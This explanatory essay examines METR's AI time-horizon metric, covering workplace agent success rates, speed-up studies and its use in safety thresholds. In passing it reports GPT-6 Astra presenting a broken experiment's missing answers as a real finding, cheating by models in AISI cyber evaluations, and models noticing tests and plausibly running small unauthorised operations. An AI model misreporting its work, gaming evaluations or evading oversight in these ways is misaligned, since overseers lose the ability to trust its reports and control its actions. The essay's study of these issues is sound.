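METR's formula can turn these rates into rough horizons. If the typical task in each band is at the band's logarithmic midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the 50% workplace horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they extrapolate from two bands to much shorter tasks.

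A horizon of 2.2 hours is close to what METR measured for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. So in October 2026, OpenAI's agents did about as well on the company's own work as GPT-5 had done on METR's tests more than a year earlier.

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how OpenAI measured success earlier that year. An AI agent classified each task's outcome, and OpenAI grouped tasks by difficulty using estimated human time. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If agents fail more often when success is hard to judge, excluding the uncertain cases makes the success rates too high.

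The rise since March may also have causes other than better agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI used an updated method for the November comparison and cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. After months of working with agents, people probably know better which tasks to give them.

Success also depended on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If both kinds of task were equally long, this gap would correspond to a nearly 40-fold difference in time horizon on October's curve. Monitoring tasks may be shorter, which would explain some of the gap. Even so, a single workplace horizon for OpenAI combines kinds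 of work on which agents' success rates differ widely.

### Help from people

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the lower figure as a 75% failure rate on complex inference coding tasks. But OpenAI's success rates count only tasks completed without human intervention, so the 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a researcher corrected it.

In September, OpenAI reported that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. At that proportion, if agents succeeded without help on 35% of tasks, their overall success rate would be above 70%, although they may have needed less help by October.

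OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as an AI system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The unaided success rates are consistent with that claim only because the definition allows for human direction.

Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use the company's models, gives an idea of how much such direction matters. For its January 2026 report, Claude estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the task had succeeded. The success rate fell to 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours when customers' programs sent requests directly to the model, and for tasks of about 19 hours in the chat app. In the app, people can correct mistakes and ask for a long job one piece at a time. They may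 also choose different tasks there, so this help may not explain the whole fivefold difference.

Another Anthropic measure isn't limited to the tasks people choose to delegate. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure weights tasks by human working time. It relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and it can't be converted into a time horizon because it doesn't give success rates by task length.

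Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

### Naam's comparison

Naam used the OpenAI and Google data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Because METR has not published a horizon for every model the companies use, Naam relied on horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

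The inference uses models with both an ECI score and a METR horizon to convert other models' ECI scores into horizons. The table compares these horizons, and those implied by *AI 2027*, with the workplace horizons.

| Source of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's workplace horizon | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, for matched models | 33 times as long | 41 times |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
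| ECI, for the leading model on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |

The ECI conversion gave the leading model an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing this by 133 and 177 gives the workplace horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. If the matched comparison uses the same workplace figures, its models had inferred horizons between six and seven hours.

The matched comparison is fairer because staff at OpenAI and Google may not have been using the world's leading model. Comparing their results with that model's inferred horizon makes the gap about four times as large. Matching also partly addresses an objection Naam discusses, that Anthropic might be far ahead. But it can't show whether Anthropic's workplace horizons are longer, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

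Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% workplace horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The rates for March and October support this at 80%, but at 50% the difference in growth is much smaller. A horizon that doubles every five months grows 2.6-fold in seven months, compared with 3.9-fold at the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's new suite.

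### Testing the comparison

A faulty conversion could explain the whole gap only if it made the inferred horizons more than 30 times too long, an error of five doublings. The conversion seems to exaggerate the horizons, since METR's own trend implies an 80% horizon of only four to five hours for the leading models in September. But this is still 20 to 25 times OpenAI's workplace horizon.

Horizons at 50% success can be compared without the index. In June, METR measured a horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about five times the 2.2 hours estimated from OpenAI's October data. The horizon reported for the newest models on METR's new suite is a working week, about 18 times the October estimate. Most task lengths in that suite are estimates, so the true gap may be smaller, but it would still be large if METR had overestimated them by a factor of two.

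Staff choose what to delegate, and the effect of this is harder to predict. If they mostly give agents tasks they expect the agents to complete, agents would do worse on a random sample of the company's work, and the gap between tests and work would be even larger than Naam calculates. Short tasks could have the opposite effect. A researcher who can fix something in ten minutes may not bother to explain it to an agent, so the ten-minute tasks agents get might be unusually awkward. That would lower the 80% horizon in particular, since it depends on short tasks.

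Some delegated tasks may also be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong. METR checks its tasks and removes faulty ones, but nobody does this for everyday requests.

If a fifth of the tasks in each of OpenAI's bands were impossible, the October success rates on the rest would be 57.5% and about 44%, instead of 46% and 35%. The 50% horizon would rise from 2.2 hours to 4.1, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44. Impossible tasks could therefore make a considerable difference, but a fifth is far too few to explain a 33-fold gap. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, so the impossible share there can't have been much more than a fifth, though it could have been higher for other work.

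### When people judge the result

Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work and held them to the standards it uses for employees. In the October version of the test, it gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as Epoch AI's employees do.

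The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the work, because a human employee who submitted any of these results would have had to revise it or start again. Partial scores can hide the need for rework. If a task has ten criteria and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each, its average score is 95%, but it meets all ten only about 60% of the time.

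One failure would have been hard to detect with an automatic test. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on the tested models' output length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities instead of a mistake in the experiment. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style.

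Epoch AI had removed another charting task because Fable 5.1 usually completed it acceptably on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that AI can do helps the test find remaining weaknesses, but it also makes the results understate how much of Epoch AI's work agents can do. In November, Hong reported on six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and still none met the employee standard.

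Mertens and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech surveyed workers who were much easier to satisfy, approving about 60% of AI answers. But the prompts in this survey contained all the necessary information, while Epoch AI's models had to find it themselves. The difference is consistent with lack of context being a major obstacle for agents, but the studies also used different tasks and standards.

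In software, METR has compared automatic tests with the judgement of people who maintain the code. In 2025, it ran an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge into the projects. Common problems included missing documentation and tests, and code that didn't meet the projects' standards.

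In a larger study published in March 2026, METR asked maintainers of three projects to review AI-written code for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software repairs. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the benchmark's tests. The agents could not revise their code after review, as a human contributor would, so some rejected repairs may have needed only small changes.

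Stricter grading can greatly shorten a time horizon. If maintainers rejected half of all code that passed the tests, regardless of task length, an agent's success rate could never exceed 50%, even on the easiest tasks. The agent would then have no meaningful 50% horizon, though its code might still save the maintainers a lot of time.

### Speed-up

The length of task an agent can complete alone does not measure how much time it saves people. An agent may save time by doing most of a job even if it never finishes one, and an agent that finishes half its jobs may waste more time on the other half than it saves. METR has therefore tried to measure speed-up in experiments with people.

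In METR's first experiment, which ran from February to June 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They chose their tasks before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

METR began a similar experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones. Neither result rules out a slowdown, since the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for new ones.

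Developers' growing reliance on AI had undermined the experiment. Between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The experiment therefore lacked many of the tasks and developers that AI probably sped up most. METR thought the true speed-up was likely higher than its estimates but couldn't say by how much.

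Developers who used several agents at once also struggled to report how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR suggested several improvements, such as giving everyone the same task.

METR tried this in a pilot study published on 30 November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model, or trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

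This design stops participants from choosing tasks that suit AI. But the figure of 1.8 compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. The figure also depends on how results improve over time. If people using Opus 4.6 made little progress in their last few hours, a slightly better result with Fable 5 would look like a large time saving. METR's earlier tests also showed that Opus 4.6 was unusually good at making programs perform better, so the speed-up may differ for other research.

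An increase in speed doesn't always bring an equal increase in value. For example, a researcher might use an agent to produce ten extra charts very quickly when only one is useful. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. It defined speed as the difference in how long tasks take, and value as what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable.

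Even a reliable speed-up on coding doesn't translate directly into faster research, because researchers do other things too. In an analysis of Anthropic's researchers, Kwa used this formula:

U = [s × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ − 1))

U is the increase in a researcher's total output, s is the share of time spent on coding before AI, and g is how many times faster coding becomes. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, σ measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. When σ is zero, researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. The table assumes researchers spent half their time coding before AI.

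| Ease of substitution (σ) | Output if coding is 2 times as fast | Output if coding is 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 5.5 times |

The ease of substitution (σ) makes little difference to output when coding is only twice as fast, but when coding is ten times as fast, output could rise by 1.8 to 5.5 times, depending on σ. Kwa didn't know which value of σ applies to AI research, so he tested a range.

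OpenAI's November report gives an indirect estimate of the value of agents. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep access to the best agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means 60% of the team with agents would be worth at least as much as the whole team without them, so each person would be worth at least about 1.7 times as much. But the question was hypothetical, and the developers in METR's first experiment thought AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down.

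For each researcher, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. Counting these hours as human labour would therefore give a much larger gain than the researchers' own answers imply.

### What could explain the gap

Agents did far worse on OpenAI's delegated work than the horizons from tests would suggest, and familiarity with the project could explain most of the difference. In METR's small comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same tasks. The explanation depends on OpenAI's human times being for researchers who already know the project. If they are, a 12-minute workplace horizon would correspond to 1 to 3.6 hours for a newcomer, and the top of this range is close to the four to five hours that METR's trend implies.

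Messier tasks, stricter standards and unnecessary interventions could explain the rest, or much of the gap if the difference in context is smaller. Companies also train models on tasks that programs can score, which may improve their test results more than their everyday work. The following data would help to separate these explanations:

| Possible explanation | Useful data | Result that would support it |
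|---|---|---|
| Staff have context that METR's contractors lack | Times for insiders and newcomers on the same delegated tasks | Newcomers take many times as long |
| People step in when they don't need to | Repeat runs with nobody available to help | Unaided success rises |
| Staff delegate unrepresentative tasks | Agents' results on a random sample of the company's work | Success differs from that on delegated tasks |
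| Many requests are impossible | Experts' attempts at tasks that agents failed | Experts often fail too |
| Automatic tests are too lenient | Reviews of test and workplace results by the same people, using one standard | Reviewers reject much of the work that passed the tests |
| Training favours tasks that programs can score | Results on new tasks of equal human length, with and without automatic scoring | Agents do worse on the tasks without it, even when people grade both |

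A good first step would be to time insiders and newcomers on a few dozen tasks of one or two hours, which would be far quicker to time than METR's week-long ones. The results would show whether an hour of human work means the same thing in workplace horizons as in METR's.

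## How governments and companies use the metric

Governments and companies can use a time horizon as background evidence, as a warning sign or as a formal threshold. Background evidence helps people understand how fast AI is advancing, but nobody has to act when the time horizon rises. A warning sign prompts closer checks, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities. A formal threshold triggers duties set in advance, such as stronger security. An error of a factor of two hardly matters for background evidence, but it can change whether a formal threshold is crossed.

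### The International AI Safety Report

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 independent experts, uses METR's results as background evidence of both AI's current limits and its rapid progress. According to the report, the best systems succeed half the time on software tasks of just over two hours, and 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. The experts conclude that "reliable automation of long or complex tasks remains infeasible". In their outlook to 2030, the experts expect that if 80% horizons keep doubling every seven months, AI will complete software projects lasting hours by 2027 or 2028, and projects lasting days by the end of the decade.

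The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many professions would need a success rate above 80%, and that real projects involve incomplete information and limited resources, which the test tasks do not. It does not link any action to a particular time horizon. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains on its web page *International AI safety report 2026*, updated in June 2026, that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

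Background evidence can still mislead if it is out of date. The experts considered only evidence published before December 2025, and the seven-month doubling time came from METR's original paper. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated that METR's 80% horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 26 minutes in August 2025. From there, models would reach eight hours in early 2028 if the horizon doubled every seven months, but in early 2027 if it doubled every 4.2 months. A government that planned around the report's trend could therefore have a year less to prepare than it expected.

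The report also includes four scenarios for 2030 by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They describe AI partly by the length of the tasks it can do. If progress stalls, AI does many tasks that take people hours, but with substantial human support. If rapid progress continues, it does many professional tasks that might take people a month. The other two scenarios are slower progress and an acceleration to human-level remote workers, and the OECD considers all four plausible. Task length helps readers picture the scenarios, but they also depend on abilities that METR's horizons don't measure separately, such as learning on the job and dealing with other people.

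### The UK's cyber horizons

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, calculates its own time horizons for cyberattacks. It published its latest doubling time in May 2026 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It reports 80% horizons and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

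In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI time horizons on cyber tasks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At that rate, horizons grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the earlier rate. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

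AISI's suite was also reaching its ceiling. Only six of its tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without the token limit, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

AISI says it tracks the pace of progress "to help inform how governments prepare for frontier AI". It works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber agency, which advises businesses. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, aimed more broadly to promote "a shared understanding among governments, industry, and the public". AISI went further in the May post, urging organisations to strengthen their security while there was still time. But it didn't set a horizon at which anyone must act, and it cautioned that the trend can't show when AI will reach a particular capability threshold.

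The UK's more urgent warning followed a different kind of test. In December 2026, NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* and told organisations to reassess their risk and expose less of their systems to the internet. Two AI models had just solved AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A range result is closer to the harm that NCSC wants to prevent because it shows that a model can carry out a whole attack. Organisations had months of notice from the horizon trend that such results might be coming.

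### What company frameworks use instead

Anthropic once used human working time in its safety policy. In an October 2024 review, it wrote that its tests of how well models work autonomously assessed a benchmark of "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours". Models soon exceeded that range, and any other fixed number of hours would probably need frequent revision too.

Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research concerns the pace of progress. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), a model crossed the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling the rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve, which is harder.

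Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities, where automated research is a plausible major cause and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

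In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

On METR's chart, a change in pace appears as a change in the trend's slope. If horizons normally double every seven months, twice that pace would mean doubling every three and a half. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026 would nearly meet that standard. But if the normal rate is METR's 4.3 months for models since 2023, horizons would have to double in just over two months, and the reported pace is only 1.2 times normal. A threshold based on pace therefore depends on the choice of baseline as much as a threshold in hours depends on the choice of tasks. Someone must also decide how much of the acceleration AI caused. In October, METR estimated that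 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is almost exactly at the threshold, with plausible values on both sides.

Anthropic has had to make similar judgements about individual models. In February, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling out that it had required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage to avoid relying on those assessments alone. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and didn't cross the acceleration threshold either.

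Anthropic says that if the threshold were crossed, it would log all critical AI development work and have AI check the logs for problems, carry out ambitious security research, and publish risk reports that an outside expert has reviewed. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but doesn't promise to follow them alone. It adds that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" might sensibly trigger less demanding measures. A time horizon could serve as such a threshold, though Anthropic doesn't propose one.

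OpenAI also defines its most serious cyber category by what a model can do, not by task length. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that, based on its own evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon likewise considered whether AI was accelerating research from end to end.

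Companies still use human hours to describe how hard a test is. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. Three tasks are too few to estimate a time horizon.

### The case for and against a threshold in hours

A threshold in hours would be easy to understand, because even an official who has never heard of RE-Bench can picture a working week. It would also make companies comparable if one evaluator ran the same test on all their models. At present, each company applies its own framework to its own evidence.

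The main advantage of a threshold based on time horizons is that officials could estimate when models will reach it. If the best models have a horizon of 10 hours and horizons double every 4.3 months, they will reach 40 hours in about nine months. Officials could use those months to hire testers or write security rules. A pass-or-fail test on a cyber range gives much less notice, because models may go from never succeeding to succeeding often within one or two releases.

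However, the number of hours depends heavily on how the evaluator runs the test. In *More compute, more capability* (mid-2026), AISI raised the limit on each cyber task from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, and the best models' 80% horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that difference equals 13 months of progress. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest ones first. For example, AISI estimates that one of the attacks would take an expert 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

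A low token limit is reasonable for following a trend, since every model faces the same conditions and the results stay within the range the task suite can measure. For a safety threshold, the evaluator should allow as many tokens as a determined attacker might use. The limit also affects the trend, which AISI found was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at a low limit for models released over the previous year, because newer models make better use of a large number of tokens.

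A model's time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, an article in The Decoder, describes a study in which the AI safety firm Lyptus Research applied METR's method to cyberattacks. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about three hours in that study, a quarter of METR's estimate for software tasks. A rule with an eight-hour threshold would have covered the model if measured on METR's suite but not on Lyptus's. Lawmakers could name one suite in the rule, but then they would have to decide what happens when its maintainers correct an error or replace the tasks.

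Hours also have no direct link to harm. A model might do the equivalent of a working week on a harmless database migration, while a short piece of advice on making a weapon could be very dangerous. METR uses more than time horizons to judge danger. In its first Frontier Risk Report, it combined six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges with private information about how four companies used their models, how those models behaved, and how well the companies monitored them. It found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation inside a company, but not hide a large one from an active investigation.

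A threshold would also change developers' incentives. A company that wants to advertise a capable model has a reason to train it on tasks like those in the test, which can inflate the score. A company that wants to avoid extra duties could instead test with few tokens or simple agent software and report a shorter horizon. Cheating by models makes this harder to police. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and the way an evaluator scores cheating can change a horizon a great deal, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. An independent evaluator with fixed rules would reduce the problem, but models could still notice that they are being tested, which the International AI Safety Report describes as increasingly common.

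An independent horizon evaluation by METR typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR publishes the results only once the model is public. In May, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon estimate. A rule requiring a review before release would need a different arrangement, as well as a provision for models that have no estimate.

### A review at 40 hours

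Suppose a government required a safety review for any model with a 40-hour horizon. The rule would have to specify a success rate. Based on the ratios METR has measured, a model with an 80% horizon of 40 hours would have a 50% horizon of roughly 160 to 400 hours, so setting the rule at 80% rather than 50% could delay the review by two or three doublings of the horizon.

Even if the rule specified the 50% horizon and METR's old suite, it would still be unclear whether to review Mythos Preview. Its estimated horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from about 5 to 66 hours. The table shows how three versions of the rule would apply to both models.

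| A review is required if | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| the best estimate is at least 40 hours | No | Undecided, since "at least 16" sets no upper limit |
| the whole interval is above 40 hours | No | No |
| the interval includes or exceeds 40 hours | Yes | Yes |

Requiring the whole interval to be above 40 hours would protect developers from false alarms. But the interval is wide mainly because the suite has so few long tasks, so a capable model would escape review because the test was poor. Requiring a review whenever 40 hours can't be ruled out avoids this, and resembles how OpenAI treated Astra. It would also have required a review of Opus 4.6, whose best estimate was less than a third of the limit. Opus 4.6 would even seem a more urgent case than Mythos Preview, because its interval extends further, although Mythos Preview did better on the same tasks.

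The LessWrong post converted Mythos Preview's score on a capability index into a 50% horizon of 87 hours, more than twice the limit. That estimate doesn't settle the matter, because nobody can check it against a reliably measured horizon of that length.

A government could instead weigh the costs. If p is the chance that the true horizon is above 40 hours, R the cost of a review, and L the expected loss from skipping one that was needed, a review is worthwhile when:

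pL > R

Fitting a bell curve to Mythos Preview's interval on a logarithmic scale gives a p of about 10%. A review would be worthwhile if the harm from skipping a needed one were more than ten times the burden of holding one. That condition is easy to accept for a few weeks of extra testing, but much harder to accept for a long ban on release. The 10% estimate is also shaky, because METR considers the suite unreliable above 16 hours. This favours using a horizon as a warning sign that starts a light review, and basing heavier duties on what the review finds.

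METR's newer suite has longer tasks, so it should measure a 40-hour horizon better. But the horizon reported for the best models in autumn 2026 is a working week, right at the limit, so an error in the suite's estimates of how long tasks take humans could change whether the rule applies.

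## Where the readings conflict

A government that reviews AI models at a time horizon of 40 hours and a forecaster who extends the trend to 167 hours both use METR's measure, but for different purposes. They don't have to agree on what it means. Sociologists and historians of science have studied this kind of cooperation, and two of their accounts help explain why the time horizon spread so easily and why people argue about it.

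### A museum and a radar laboratory

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) describes the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley. Annie Alexander founded the museum in 1908 to record California's wildlife before it disappeared. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence of how changing environments drive evolution. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and cared about conservation. Trappers wanted money, and Alexander complained that they kept breaking the animals' skulls. The university's administrators judged the museum by the funds and prestige it brought in.

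These people never agreed on what the museum was for. They could work together partly because Grinnell gave the collectors strict but simple instructions for preserving an animal and recording where they had caught it, which they could follow without knowing evolutionary theory. They also shared what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, things that several communities use together while each gives them its own meaning. California was one example. The collectors' maps showed trails and campsites and the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline.

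In *Trading Zone*, the historian of science Peter Galison starts from the observation that two groups can trade even if they disagree completely about what the goods mean. A trading zone is where they work out how to trade. At the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, physicists and engineers had to solve problems together. The physicist Julian Schwinger learned from the engineers to replace the full physics of a microwave component with a simple imaginary circuit that kept only the properties that mattered for their measurements.

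Groups that trade regularly often develop a pidgin, a simplified shared language. The Motu, in what is now Papua New Guinea, used a stripped-down version of their own language to trade pots and sea products for game. Galison sees something similar in a physics textbook that Sidney Drell and James Bjorken split into two volumes. The volume for experimenters gave rules for calculating results and left out many of the proofs. One symbol stood for a single particle's wave function in that volume, but in the other it stood for a field that creates and destroys particles. Experimenters and theorists could still agree on how to calculate electron scattering.

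METR's headline figure is much like a pidgin. According to Galison, languages can simplify by losing their subordinate clauses, and time horizons lose their qualifications in the same way. "Claude Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon" leaves out that METR expects the model to succeed only half the time, that the tasks are like those in METR's suite, and that 12 hours is how long they would take a skilled person new to the project.

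### Is the time horizon a boundary object?

Star and Griesemer's definition requires a boundary object to be flexible enough for each group to use in its own way. The time horizon meets this requirement, since an evaluator can treat 12 hours as a test result while an economist treats it as an amount of labour.

A shared measure must also remain recognisably the same thing wherever people use it, and the time horizon does less well on this. People who cite METR's chart are discussing the same measurements, but researchers now also use the name "time horizon" for figures calculated from a capability index, company records or an AI's guesses at human working times. The museum that Star and Griesemer studied prevented this sort of confusion by labelling its specimens. A zoologist told them that without a label, a specimen is "just dead meat". A time horizon also needs a label that gives at least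 the success rate, the tasks and test conditions such as the token limit.

Another condition is that the object gives each group the information it needs. METR's results do this for evaluators who want to compare models, and largely for forecasters. They don't show how long people spend checking an agent's work, which economists need to know, or how much harm a model could do, which policymakers need to know.

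Groups define boundary objects loosely when sharing them and strictly when working alone. Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, wrote that many later users of the concept had focused on the objects' flexible meaning and had often confused it with the movement between loose and strict uses. The time horizon moves mostly from strict to loose. METR publishes a strict definition, news outlets simplify it, and the simple version often replaces the strict one. In February 2026, Coast FM reported that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The doubling was in the length of tasks that AI could complete with 50% success. With a success curve as steep as GPT-5's, doubling an agent's horizon raises its chance of completing a task at the old horizon from 50% to about 64%.

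At the museum, boundary objects grew out of the shared work, and no single person or group designed them. The time horizon does not meet this condition, because METR designed it and still chooses the tasks, decides which models to test and corrects mistakes in the method.

A single designer need not be a serious problem. Grinnell designed the collectors' methods, and Star and Griesemer count standardised forms among their boundary objects. But the collectors filled in the forms and sent back specimens, whereas most users of the time horizon only receive it. METR publishes its code and data, so ErnestScribbler and others have been able to recalculate the horizons, but adding long tasks is much harder for outsiders. Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and doubts that many experienced programmers would take the job.

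Galison mentions a conjecture that pidgins last longer when three or more languages contribute to them, because no single group can then absorb the pidgin back into its own language. Many groups use the time horizon, but METR can still change everyone's numbers by changing its task suite. METR's staff also come from several of these groups. Cotra was a forecaster before she joined, Cunningham is an economist, and Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, contributed to the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Having such people at METR probably makes it easier to notice when one group misunderstands another.

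None of this makes the time horizon accurate. Galison says explicitly that cooperation between groups doesn't guarantee that they get closer to the truth. In Transformer, Witkin sees the chart's popularity as a warning that flawed research can persuade even experts if it makes a widely accepted story look rigorous. That may well explain why some people share the chart, but it isn't evidence that the chart is wrong. The doubling time has also held up when people outside METR reanalysed the data.

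### What each group means by an hour

*The Boundaries of Boundary Objects* cites Geoffrey Bowker and Star's argument that people come to see a classification as natural and forget the circumstances that produced it. This is especially easy with hours, because everyone knows what an hour is, so readers may not think to ask whose hour it is or what that person was doing.

The table shows how four groups typically interpret the time horizon. Individuals within each group differ, and none of the groups has published conditions for giving up the metric. The last column is therefore a judgement based on what their members have done or objected to so far.

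| Group | What an "hour" is | Success rate needed | Tasks it generalises to | What would make the group abandon the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A measure of difficulty, in the working time of a skilled newcomer | 50%, which is easiest to measure | Self-contained tasks like those in the suite | Human time stops predicting success, or nobody can supply tasks hard enough for the best models |
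| Forecasters | A position on a trend line | Any fixed rate for the trend, often 80% for a milestone | Future AI research, after an allowance for messier work | The trend stops predicting new results, or no horizon corresponds to the milestone |
| Economists | An hour of paid labour | Whatever rate saves money after checking and repairs | The tasks in an occupation or a whole economy | Task length doesn't predict success in ordinary jobs, or direct measures of time saved become good enough |
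| Policymakers | A familiar way to picture how complex a task AI can handle | Low for an attack that someone can retry, very high for a public service | Work that could cause harm or replace workers | Test settings matter more than the model, or direct tests of danger give enough warning |

Some people have already replaced time horizons for particular purposes. The AI Futures Project switched to coding uplift, and Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates. The UK's cyber agency issued its most urgent warning after AI models completed a simulated attack.

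Many arguments about the time horizon start when someone takes a number that suits one group's purpose and interprets it the way another group would. Four of these arguments come up repeatedly. Some are about facts, while others arise because people define a term differently or want the number for different purposes.

### Level against trend

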